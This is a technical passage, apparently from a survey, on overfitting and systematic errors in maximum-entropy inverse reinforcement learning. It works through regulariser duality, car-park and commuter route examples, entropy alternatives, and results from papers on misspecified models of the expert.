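| Any cost, no penalty | Infinite unless every entry matches |
| Penalty (α/2) Σ c² | Σ (mismatch)² / (2α) |
| Penalty β Σ \|c\| | Zero if no entry is off by more than β, otherwise infinite |
| Weighted sum of features, any weights | Infinite unless the feature averages match |
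| Weighted sum of features, squared weights adding up to at most 1 | Distance between the two lists of feature averages |

Ho and Ermon's own imitation algorithm uses another regulariser, whose conjugate measures how well a classifier can tell the policy from the expert.

### An unrestricted cost reproduces the sample

If ψ is constant, the learner can use any cost function without penalty. When the policy visits some state-action pair more often than the expert did, raising the cost of that pair makes the gap between their expected costs arbitrarily large. The conjugate is therefore infinite unless the two occupancy measures are identical. Entropy cannot offset an infinite penalty, so the policy reproduces the recorded occupancy exactly for every positive λ.

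Ho and Ermon prove this corollary by treating the problem as maximising causal entropy subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state-action pair. The costs are the multipliers on these constraints, just as feature weights are the multipliers when the learner matches features. Only one occupancy measure satisfies all the constraints, so the entropy term cannot change the solution or protect against overfitting. For the commuter with ten recorded trips, the resulting policy takes the highway 70% of the time and never uses the tunnel.

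The corollary needs two qualifications. The learner can approach an exact match but never reach it, because only an infinite cost would reduce the probability of taking the tunnel to zero. In a random environment, an exact match may not exist. For example, if traffic was unusually light on the recorded trips, there may be no policy that produces their occupancy measure on average.

λ has no effect on the policy here, but it does change the cost. For a single choice with recorded frequencies p, the fitted cost of action a is −λ log p(a), plus any constant. The cost differences are proportional to λ, so λ cancels only if the analyst uses the same value to fit the costs and to compute the policy. Suppose the analyst fits costs with λ = 1 to an expert who chooses between two actions with frequencies of 80% and 20%. Computing the policy with λ = 0.5 changes the frequencies to 94% and 6%, while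 λ = 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. Changing λ after the fit makes the policy more or less random without any reference to the data.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that maximum-entropy IRL with a flexible enough cost is equivalent to behavioural cloning. For any policy π that cloning might fit, the cost c(s,a) = −λ log π(a|s) gives every state a soft value of −λ log Σ π(a|s), which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Q therefore equals c, and the softmax rule gives π back. If the learner searches over costs of this form, its objective equals λ times the negative log-likelihood that cloning minimises. Provided that the candidate policies have bounded log-probabilities, the equivalence holds for finite samples as well as with unlimited data, so the two methods fit the same policy and overfit equally.

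*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses the same link in an algorithm that first estimates the expert's policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty on the policy, then computes a reward from the estimate. This penalty, which is separate from the entropy term, controls the estimation error. The error bounds depend on the sample size and the complexity of the policy class.

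### Three car parks

A single choice among three actions can show what happens between an exact match and complete randomness. Suppose a driver arriving at work chooses among car parks A, B and C. In ten recorded arrivals, the driver used A eight times, B twice and C never, so the recorded frequencies are p = (0.8, 0.2, 0). Because there is only one state and one step, the occupancy measure is the policy.

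Let the learner penalise costs by (α/2) Σ c². For a given policy π, the best cost is

c_i = (π_i − p_i) / α

A car park that the policy uses too often has a positive cost, and one that it uses too rarely has a negative cost. The soft-optimal policy for these costs is proportional to exp(−c_i/λ). Substituting the first formula into the second gives

π_i ∝ exp((p_i − π_i) / κ), where κ = αλ

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve it numerically. For κ = 0.1, the solution is (0.694, 0.212, 0.094). At this solution, the exponents are 1.06, −0.12 and −0.94, and exponentiating and rescaling them gives the same probabilities up to rounding.

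The table shows solutions for several values of κ and the divergence from the true policy to each estimate, calculated with natural logarithms. One divergence column assumes the driver really uses C 10% of the time, in which case about 35% of ten-arrival samples would not include C. The other assumes the recorded frequencies are exactly right.

| κ | A | B | C | Divergence if truth is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Divergence if truth is (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
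|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.783 | 0.197 | 0.020 | 0.086 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.694 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.294 | 0.251 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

If the driver sometimes uses C, moderate smoothing reduces the divergence from infinite to negligible, but too much smoothing makes the estimate worse again. If the driver never uses C, any smoothing makes the estimate worse, and more smoothing makes it worse still. The ten recorded arrivals are the same in both cases, so the learner can't determine from them which column applies. It needs more demonstrations or prior knowledge, such as the fact that C is closed to this driver.

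The policy depends on α and the entropy weight λ only through their product, αλ. Setting λ = 1 and α = 0.1 gives the same probabilities as λ = 0.1 and α = 1, although the costs are ten times larger in the first case. A larger entropy weight pulls the policy away from the data here only because the penalty on costs allows the policy and the data to differ.

If either factor is zero, the policy again matches the sample exactly. With α = 0, the cost is unrestricted and the corollary applies. With λ = 0, there is no entropy term to move the policy away from the sample. The fitted cost (π_i − p_i)/α is then zero for all three car parks, so every policy is optimal for it. The joint problem still has the recorded frequencies as its solution, but reinforcement learning on the fitted cost could return any policy. This second step needs a positive entropy weight to recover the policy from the joint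 problem.

The nearly perfect result at κ = 0.1 is partly luck. The sample overstated A's frequency by ten percentage points, and the smoothing happened to lower it by almost the same amount. With unlimited demonstrations from the driver who uses C 10% of the time, the recorded frequencies would be correct, and κ = 0.1 would distort them to (0.62, 0.22, 0.16). The divergence would be 0.018, about 30 times what it was with the sample of ten. A penalty of fixed strength thus leaves an error that more demonstrations can't remove, so the penalty should weaken as demonstrations accumulate.

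### When the cost depends on a few features

Most early IRL methods restricted the cost instead of penalising it. If the cost must be a weighted sum of features, with no limit on the weights, the mismatch penalty is zero for every policy that matches the expert's feature averages. The entropy term then selects the most random of these policies.

For the commuter, matching only the average mileage gave a 70/15/15 split. The entropy term pulls the policy's split between bridge and tunnel well away from the demonstrations, but not the highway's share. The term's strength again makes no difference as long as it is positive, because the fitted penalty per mile grows in proportion to it.

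A limit on the weights changes this. The original feature-matching algorithm of Abbeel and Ng requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, which would cap the commuter's cost at 1 per mile. An exact match requires a cost of 1.54λ per mile, so it is possible only up to λ = 0.65. Beyond that, the cost stays at 1 and the policy becomes more random as λ grows. At λ = 1, the three routes get 58%, 21% and 21%. The cap helps here because the true shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. Ho and Ermon note that enlarging the set of permitted costs has the same effect as reducing the entropy weight.

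Another early restriction, from Syed and Schapire, requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. The penalty then depends on the feature where the policy does worst relative to the expert, and a policy that accumulates less of every feature than the expert does better than one that matches the expert. This suits cases where the analyst knows that each feature, such as mileage or collisions, is undesirable. With mileage as the only feature and no entropy term, the learner would send the commuter down the highway on every trip, which would sensibly reduce mileage but poorly predict what the commuter does.

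A restricted cost reduces overfitting only to the extent that its features describe the expert's preferences. Ho and Ermon warn that if no permitted cost explains the expert's behaviour, the learned policy may not resemble the expert's at all. For example, a cost based only on mileage cannot explain the behaviour of the commuter who dislikes heights.

A good restriction can help a lot. The fitted 70/15/15 policy diverges from the commuter's true policy by only 0.023, while a policy that copies the recorded routes has infinite divergence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general result for rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. With n demonstrations, the divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's exceeds the smallest that the features allow by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank only in proportion to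 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in data reduced them tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The new result does not require the demonstrations to cover every state. It also holds when no permitted reward explains the expert's behavior, but then the smallest achievable divergence remains as a systematic error.

In the same paper, the excess error in the IRL objective equals the entropy weight λ times the excess divergence, so a larger λ does not by itself mean that the learned policy is closer to the expert or further away.

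### Relaxing the match

Even a weighted sum of features can overfit if there are many features. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, ran into this problem when using maximum entropy to map where bird species live. They had a list of places where observers had recorded each species, often a hundred or fewer, and features describing the climate and terrain. Some features indicated whether a variable such as temperature exceeded a threshold. With a feature for every possible threshold, exact matching gives zero probability to any temperature absent from the records, just as exact occupancy matching gives zero probability to the tunnel.

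Dudík and colleagues write that maximum entropy "can severely overfit training data" when its constraints come from sample averages. Sample averages almost never equal the true averages, so even the true distribution almost never satisfies these constraints. Dudík (2007) also warns in a doctoral dissertation that maximum entropy is likely to overfit small datasets.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire first published their remedy in *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation* (2004). It lets each average differ from its recorded value by up to β, which is equivalent to a penalty of β times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The equivalence is the same kind of duality as in Ho and Ermon's theorem.

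The allowance should be just wide enough to include the true averages. For n features that each lie between 0 and 1, and m independent samples, a standard inequality shows that all the sample averages are within

β = √(ln(2n/δ) / (2m))

of the true averages with probability at least 1 − δ. When that happens, the fitted weights θ̂ satisfy

L(θ̂) ≤ L(θ*) + 2β Σ |θ*_j|

Here L is the expected log loss on new data, and θ* is any other set of weights, including the best one. The proof takes three steps:

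1. For any weights θ, the loss on the sample and the loss on new data differ by at most β Σ |θ_j|, because the averages differ by at most β.
2. The loss of θ̂ on new data is therefore at most its sample loss plus its penalty, and this is the quantity that θ̂ minimises. It cannot exceed the same quantity for θ*.
3. Replacing the sample loss of θ* by its loss on new data adds at most another β Σ |θ*_j|.

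The taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues had 22 features. If each were scaled to between 0 and 1, a 95% guarantee from 100 independent trips would require an allowance of 0.18, and 10,000 trips would reduce it to 0.018. With 22,000 features, the allowance for 100 trips would rise from 0.18 to 0.26. The number of features therefore matters much less than the number of demonstrations, as long as the sum of the absolute weights stays moderate. An expert with strong preferences has large weights, which weaken the guarantee.

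These allowances are cautious. In their bird experiments, Dudík and colleagues made each allowance proportional to the standard error of its feature average and set the overall scale with a single tuning constant. They also describe a comparison of twelve methods for modelling species, in which maximum entropy was among the best. The version tested included the penalty on weights, so its good performance is not evidence that entropy alone prevents overfitting.

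Dudík and colleagues also analyse the squared penalty from the car-park example. With λ = 1, their bound on the excess loss is

(squared error of the sample averages) / α + (α/2) Σ θ*_j²

As the penalty grows stronger, the first term falls and the second rises. If the driver's true frequencies are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the bound is 0.02/α + 0.97α, which is smallest at α = 0.14. That is close to the best value in the table, although the bound is very loose. At α = 0.1, the bound on the excess loss is 0.30, while the actual excess loss is 0.0006.

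With the absolute-value penalty, the entropy weight λ has no effect on the car-park policy as long as it is positive. An allowance of 0.1 permits any frequencies within 0.1 of the recorded ones without penalty and rules out all others, so the policy is always the most random of the permitted options, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Under the squared penalty, a larger λ makes the policy more random but increases the mismatch. Whether raising the entropy weight can reduce overfitting therefore depends on the form of the cost regulariser.

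### The guarantee behind "least biased"

The claim that maximum entropy gives the "least biased" explanation, which Alkır and colleagues repeated in 2026, has a precise mathematical counterpart. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) describe a game between a forecaster and nature. The forecaster announces probabilities, and nature then chooses the true distribution from a set Γ that the forecaster knows. The forecaster's loss is −log of the probability announced for the actual outcome. When Γ consists of all distributions with given averages, the maximum-entropy distribution in Γ is the forecast that minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

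In the commute example, let Γ contain every mixture of the three routes that averages 5.3 miles. Each mixture gives the highway 70% and divides the remaining 30% between the bridge and the tunnel in any proportion. The maximum-entropy forecast of 70/15/15 has an expected loss of 0.82 whichever mixture is true, because it gives the bridge and the tunnel the same probability. In general, the logarithm of a maximum-entropy forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, so its expected value depends only on the feature averages, which are the same throughout Γ.

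A forecaster who instead announces 70/25/5, based on the three recorded bridge trips, has an expected loss of 0.67 if the driver always prefers the bridge to the tunnel, but 1.15 if the driver always prefers the tunnel. No forecast other than 70/15/15 can guarantee an expected loss of 0.82 or less, because the true distribution might be 70/15/15, and any other forecast would then have a higher expected loss. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues proved a worst-case guarantee for the maximum-causal-entropy policy that extends this result to sequences of decisions.

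The guarantee depends on the recorded averages being correct. If the driver's true policy is 60/20/20, the true average is 5.4 miles and the true distribution lies outside Γ. The expected loss of the 70/15/15 forecast is then 0.97, above the guaranteed maximum of 0.82. Widening Γ to include averages near the recorded one restores the guarantee whenever the true average is among them, but makes the forecast less specific.

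The guarantee is also trivial when the learner matches the recorded distribution exactly. If Γ contains only that distribution, it is the maximum-entropy forecast, and it has the best worst-case loss because there is only one case. A learner with an unrestricted cost can therefore meet the formal definition of "least biased" while reproducing all the sampling noise in the expert data.

Grünwald and Dawid point out that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy is incompatible with Bayesian updating, though they neither defend nor criticise the maximum-entropy principle. Preparing for the worst case can also be wasteful if that case is unlikely. A forecaster with good reason to think that the commuter likes bridges would do better on average by using that information.

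In *Maximum Entropy competes with Maximum Likelihood*, Allahverdyan and Martirosyan (2020) draw the unknown probabilities from a known prior distribution and measure each estimator's average divergence. With sparse data, maximum entropy can outperform even maximum likelihood with the best possible regularisation, but only with suitable prior information. One sufficient condition is that the outcomes' values tend to rank in the same order as their probabilities, or in the reverse order. For example, if longer routes are generally less popular, the average mileage contains a good deal of information about which routes drivers choose. The advantage disappears if length and popularity are unrelated.

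### Replacing Shannon entropy

Shannon entropy is one of many functions that favour random policies. Jeon and colleagues allow any strongly convex penalty on the action probabilities and give a formula for a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under it. One alternative is Tsallis entropy, whose simplest form is ½(1 − Σ π²). Like Shannon entropy, it is largest when all actions are equally probable, but its slope stays finite as a probability approaches zero. An optimal policy can therefore exclude an action entirely even if its reward is finite.

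For the car parks, reproducing the recorded frequencies exactly with Shannon entropy requires costs of 0.22λ for A, 1.61λ for B and infinity for C. With Tsallis entropy, the formula of Jeon and colleagues gives 0.04λ, 0.64λ and 0.84λ. The policy still never uses C, even though its cost is now finite, so changing the entropy doesn't prevent overfitting when the cost is unrestricted.

Jeon and colleagues state that a strictly convex penalty on the policy is not guaranteed to be strictly convex in the occupancy measure, the property that ensures a single matching solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every such penalty is strictly convex in the occupancy measure. The exact-match argument therefore extends well beyond Shannon entropy.

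They also found that the choice of entropy affects how much one can infer about the reward from the policy. With Shannon entropy, a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, which adds a quantity to the value of each state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so no decision changes. This generally fails with other penalties. In the Tsallis example, any cost of at least 0.84λ for C leads to the same policy, so the cost of C can't be determined even from perfect knowledge of the policy.

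Once the cost regulariser allows some mismatch, the type of entropy affects how the policy departs from the data. With the squared cost penalty, the Tsallis solution is a weighted average of the recorded frequencies and equal probabilities, with weight κ/(1 + κ) on the equal probabilities. At κ = 0.1, the action probabilities are (0.758, 0.212, 0.030) with Tsallis entropy and (0.694, 0.212, 0.094) with Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy gives the unseen third action more probability because its slope is infinite at zero probability. This helps if the expert sometimes takes that action, but hurts if the expert avoids it for a good reason.

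## What systematic errors does the entropy assumption introduce?

More demonstrations reduce overfitting, but they don't correct a wrong assumption about how the expert chooses. Unlimited demonstrations would reveal the expert's policy exactly, and a learner with a flexible enough cost function could reproduce that policy even if its assumption about entropy were wrong. The learned cost function would then contain the error, which would go unnoticed until someone used the function to evaluate a new road or a changed map. With a restricted cost function, the error can also distort the predicted behaviour.

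### Gambles look too attractive

In a random environment, the trajectory formula that Ziebart and colleagues used in 2008, which multiplies exp(reward) by the transition probabilities, partly treats good luck as something the expert chose. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 3 with a probability of 10% and otherwise pays nothing. The probability of each action is proportional to the total weight of the trajectories that begin with it:

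sure reward: exp(1) = 2.72

gamble: 0.1 × exp(3) + 0.9 × exp(0) = 2.91

The model therefore picks the gamble 51.7% of the time, although its expected reward is only 0.3. The causal version puts the expected reward in the exponent, which gives the gamble a weight of exp(0.3) = 1.35 and a probability of 33.2%.

The two answers differ because the trajectory model averages the exponentials of the outcomes, while the causal model takes the exponential of their average. The exponential rises so steeply that a rare large win dominates the trajectory model's average, making the gamble worth as much as a sure reward of log 2.91, or 1.07.

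In the inverse problem, this leads the learner to underestimate the prize. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal in the causal sense and takes the gamble 33.2% of the time. A learner fixes the sure reward at 1 and adjusts the prize until the trajectory model's choice probabilities match the expert's. The resulting estimate is 1.50, half the true value, and more demonstrations only narrow the estimate around that figure.

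Ziebart and colleagues started from a more careful formula, which first draws an outcome for every possible action and then applies the deterministic model to the trajectories those outcomes allow. This formula is generally intractable to compute, so they assumed that the normalising sum Z is the same for every draw. In this example, Z is 22.8 for draws where the gamble wins and 3.7 for draws where it loses. The table shows how often an agent following each rule takes the gamble, for the prize of 3 and a prize of 10.

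| Rule | 10% chance of 3 | 10% chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 approximation | 51.7% | 99.9% |
| 2008 formula before the approximation | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| Causal entropy | 33.2% | 50.0% |

The near agreement between the last two rules in the first column is a coincidence. The unapproximated formula describes an agent who knows in advance whether the gamble will win, but real agents don't know this. With a prize of 10, the gamble's expected reward equals the sure reward, so an agent who cares only about expected reward should be indifferent between the two, as the causal model predicts.

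This error doesn't arise in deterministic environments, and causal entropy removes it in stochastic ones. But the causal model still assumes that the expert values a gamble at its expected reward. If the expert enjoys or fears risk, the learned reward will misrepresent that attitude as a preference for or against the outcomes.

### Branches with more options look better

Causal entropy also makes a choice more attractive when more options follow it. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a road with one way onward, or right onto a road that splits into three equally good routes. All four routes cost the same and λ is 1. The three continuations lower the soft cost of the right turn by log 3, or 1.10, so the soft-optimal driver turns right 75% of the time.

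Now suppose the real driver turns left and right equally often. The learner can match this behaviour only by lowering the right-hand road's reward by 1.10, even though the driver doesn't dislike that road. The fitted policy is correct on the present map, but if the city closes two of the three right-hand routes, the fitted reward predicts that the driver will turn right only 25% of the time. A driver who simply divides trips equally between left and right would still turn right half the time.

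Whether the extra value is a mistake depends on how different the three routes are to the driver. In the discrete-choice models that Rawat and Rust survey, the best of three independent private shocks is worth log 3 more on average than a single one, so the extra value may well be correct for three roads through different neighbourhoods. It should be almost zero for three lanes of one road, because they share nearly all their advantages. The formula adds the same amount in both cases, so the learned cost depends on how finely the analyst has divided the map into actions.

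Ziebart and colleagues counted whole routes to avoid label bias, a problem already familiar from models that assign labels to sequences. Under the older action-by-action softmax, routes compete only at the point where they separate. When all routes are equally good, this softmax gives the commuter's highway 50% of morning trips. In the evening it gives the highway only 33%, because the highway, bridge and tunnel all leave directly from work, even though the commuter's preferences haven't changed. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third in both directions.

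This is a strong objection to the older rule, but it doesn't establish that people count routes. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested that assumption. Their starting point was the duplicates problem in the theory of choice: adding a copy of an option to a menu should hardly affect how often people choose the alternatives, but under a softmax it does. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories:

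p(τ) ∝ exp(−c(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

The similarity s is largest when two trajectories have the same features and decreases as their features differ more. If the three right-hand routes are identical, each one's weight is divided by 3, and the probability of the left-hand route returns to 50%.

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path around an obstacle, both equally long, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same paths plus two more on the right, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, the softmax over trajectories predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The second group had only 37 people, though, so a 95% interval around its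 share runs from roughly 25% to 56%. The experiment is reasonable evidence against counting every path separately, but it is too small to show whether similar paths should count as exactly one.

The miscounting also affects how much a learner infers from each demonstration. When a demonstration resembles many other possible trajectories, a learner using the softmax model has many alternative explanations for it and infers too little. When it resembles few, the learner infers too much. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, Bobu and colleagues found that inference was better when the learner used the model that had generated the data. LESS therefore helps only to the extent that people behave as it assumes.

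They also had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Such an arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so the learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent inferences from a single demonstration across samples of up to 100 alternatives, but the advantage disappeared with 300 or more. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS became the less consistent method. Bobu and colleagues could not tell whether it was also less accurate, because the participants' true preferences were unknown.

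### One temperature for every choice

Demonstrations determine only the ratio of the cost to the temperature λ, so a λ that is wrong by the same factor everywhere only rescales the inferred costs. The inferred costs become distorted when the expert's true temperature varies but the learner assumes it is constant.

Suppose a driver faces two junctions, and at each one the better road saves exactly 1 unit of cost. Near home, the driver pays attention and has a temperature of 0.5, so the driver takes the better road 88% of the time. In an unfamiliar district, the temperature is 2 and the driver takes the better road 62% of the time. A learner that assumes a temperature of λ = 1 at both junctions infers a saving of 2 near home and 0.5 in the unfamiliar district. A planner that uses these costs would accept up to 2 units of extra cost elsewhere to get the better road near home, four times what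 it would accept for the same saving in the unfamiliar district.

Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single temperature λ is unrealistic for taxi drivers, who may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others. They replace λ with a weight μ(s) that depends on the features of the state, and learn it along with the reward. The policy remains a softmax, with each state's values divided by that state's weight. Their maximum-likelihood algorithm first finds a rough reward function, then adjusts the reward and the weights together. They report better results than earlier algorithms on both human and simulated demonstrations.

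A method can imitate the expert better without having separated carelessness from indifference. The reward λ log π(a|s) reproduces any policy π exactly, and it still does if a different positive weight μ(s) replaces λ in each state. A driver who takes the better road 62% of the time may be inattentive, or may think the two roads are almost equally good. The learner can distinguish these explanations only because Bui and colleagues make the reward and the weights depend on a limited set of features, so the answer depends on which features they chose.

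Temperature can also vary between people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study rewards learned from several imperfect demonstrators. One standard maximum-entropy method gives each demonstrator a separate temperature, so that the more skilled ones count for more. Kim and colleagues prove that this can leave a permanent error. They construct datasets from which their own method can identify a suitable reward to any desired accuracy. On the same datasets, under every reward that the maximum-entropy method could return, the truly optimal policy scores lower than some other policy by at least a fixed amount.

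Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues instead use only a bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. If an analyst knows that this shortfall is at most ε, any reward function that implies a larger one must be wrong. The method keeps the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's bound, then selects the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a deliberately poor baseline policy.

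One experiment compared maximum entropy with the new method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. In one version, each demonstrator knew how to use a single portal and ignored the others. The measure was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. In a second version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The shortfall then fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the new method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

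Kim and colleagues gave every demonstrator a temperature of 1, so the experiment does not show how well individually chosen temperatures would have worked. But no temperature would have described these demonstrators accurately, because the softmax model treats mistakes as random, whereas a demonstrator who does not know about a portal misses it every time. In a smaller test, five demonstrators each knew one arithmetic tool, and a language model learned to score responses from their examples. The maximum-entropy scores ranked the optimal response above a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, compared with 70% for the new method and 50% for a constant score.

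The new method also requires information, in the form of a bound on the demonstrator's shortfall. If the analyst sets the bound too low, the method can discard the true reward, and if it is too high, the demonstrations rule out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest that analysts who don't know the bounds start with loose ones and tighten them while checking performance on validation data.

### Distant steps count for little

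Discounting introduces an error that people could easily blame on entropy, because most maximum-entropy methods use both. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, point out that occupancy measures weight step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, everything from step 500 onward carries only 0.7% of the total weight. A learner can therefore match the expert's discounted occupancy closely while behaving quite differently in later steps. Jarboui and Perchet argue that this weighting penalises policies with long mixing times, which take many steps to settle into their long-run pattern, even if that pattern matches the expert's.

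These weights remain if we remove the entropy term or replace it with another penalty, but they disappear if we keep the entropy term and remove the discount. Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly would also avoid the problem, because that measure determines the policy in every state the expert reaches. The discount causes harm when the match is only approximate, because the learner then gains little by correcting errors in the distant future.

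Their remedy is to restart the discounted sum at later steps and average the results:

E [ Σₖ η(k) Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) ]

Here η(k) is the probability of restarting at step k. If η(0) = 1, this is the ordinary objective. If η(k) is proportional to γᵏ, the weight of step n becomes proportional to (n + 1)γⁿ instead of γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, the share of the weight from step 100 onward rises from 37% to 73%, and the share from step 500 onward from 0.7% to 3.9%.

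Changing the objective affects the comparison with the expert more than the search for a policy. Jarboui and Perchet show that a policy that is optimal from every state under the usual regularised cost is also optimal under the new objective for any η. Existing algorithms that learn state values can therefore find it. The learner only has to sample later states more often when it compares the policy with the demonstrations.

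They built this sampling into Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation algorithm, which trains the policy against a classifier, and tested it on three simulated walking robots, Ant, Half-Cheetah and Hopper. As they shifted η from putting all its weight on the first step to weighting every step equally, the average divergence from the expert's behaviour fell by 25% to 60%. The true cost also fell by a factor of two to four for Ant and Half-Cheetah, but stayed about the same for Hopper, whose cost function gives similar totals to many different policies. Each result averages three training runs. Changing the discount factor in the original algorithm to 0.9 or 0.999 did not produce comparable gains.

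The sampling method in the experiments makes the cause less certain. In every run, including those of the original algorithm, Jarboui and Perchet sampled the steps of finite trajectories uniformly before applying η. The original algorithm therefore used discounting when it improved the policy, but not when it compared the policy with the expert. Uniform restarts raised the second half of each trajectory's share of the comparison from 50% to about 85%, more than removing a discount would.

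The gains may also depend on walking being repetitive. Jarboui and Perchet drew restart times from a Poisson distribution, which clusters around its average, and got the best results when the average delay was close to the length of one movement cycle, about 10 steps for Ant, 25 for Half-Cheetah and 40 for Hopper.

### Experts who do not follow the softmax rule

All the methods so far assume a rule connecting the expert's preferences to behaviour, but people will not follow any such rule exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the rule can be before the learner infers the wrong reward, assuming unlimited data. Their strictest test requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

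For the causal-entropy model, they prove that the learner passes this test if the only mistake is the value of λ. The true λ may depend on the expert's reward function, as long as it is the same in every state. Any other departure from the model can change the ranking, including a temperature that varies between junctions, as in the example above.

The older action-by-action softmax is just as fragile under this test, but it does better under a weaker test, which requires only that the learned reward have the same optimal policies as the true reward. Skalse and Abate show that it passes the weaker test whenever the expert takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, even if the expert's probabilities don't follow a softmax.

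The causal-entropy model has no such general guarantee, because a soft-optimal agent can prefer an inferior action that leaves more options open. If each of the three right-hand routes has a reward 1 lower than the left-hand route, the soft-optimal driver still turns right 52% of the time. A learner that assumes this behaviour can conclude that the action an expert takes most often is not the best one. The older softmax is worse at predicting routes because of label bias, but it can be safer for inferring what the expert considers best. Skalse and Abate place causal entropy between this softmax and the assumption of perfect optimality, which is not robust to any misspecification.

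Neither softmax model guarantees the right optimal policy if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.5 can take a reward of 4 now or 6 one step later. The later reward is worth 3 now, so the expert takes the immediate one 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 fits the same choices by estimating the later reward as 3.33, which wrongly attributes the expert's impatience to a smaller reward. With the true rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, the best choice would be to wait, since 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, but a policy optimized for the learned rewards takes the 4.

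Skalse and Abate prove the same for wrong transition probabilities. For example, a commuter who overestimates how often the bridge is jammed will appear to dislike the bridge. Skalse and Abate also point out that their tests require exact agreement, so a slightly wrong discount factor fails even if the learned reward is nearly right. The theorems therefore can't be used to estimate how large the error will be.

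Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, tried to bound the error in the inferred reward when the assumed model of the expert is wrong. They first show that, for any dataset with continuous actions, they can construct an expert whose policy is as close as desired to the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest possible value. They do this by changing the expert's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions. This extreme case depends on the dataset being finite, and they consider it unlikely in practice.

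Their positive result requires the log-probabilities of actions to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, once raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/k times the average divergence of the expert's policy from the assumed one, where k measures the strength of the curvature. A more accurate model of the expert therefore lowers this bound.

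Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. The bound is proportional to the difference between the two factors, which is reassuring, but it may be too loose to be useful in practice. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the bound is 100. An expert who always picks the same one of five actions has a divergence of only 1.6 from a model that picks among them at random.

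Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In three grid worlds, simulated experts either underestimated the chance of slipping in an unintended direction or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the experts became more biased. Hong and colleagues then collected trajectories from ten people playing the game Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these players and moved the learner's model of the expert in steps from near-optimal play toward that policy. The reward error decreased as the model got closer to the policy.

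Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward can change the parameters a lot without changing any preference. Two tiny rewards of opposite sign are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is unaffected by scale and potential shaping, and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically. Using this measure, they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and do not establish when the concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

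Inferring the expert's decision rule from the same demonstrations does not alone solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that preferring the simplest joint explanation is not enough to recover both the rule and the reward from one dataset.

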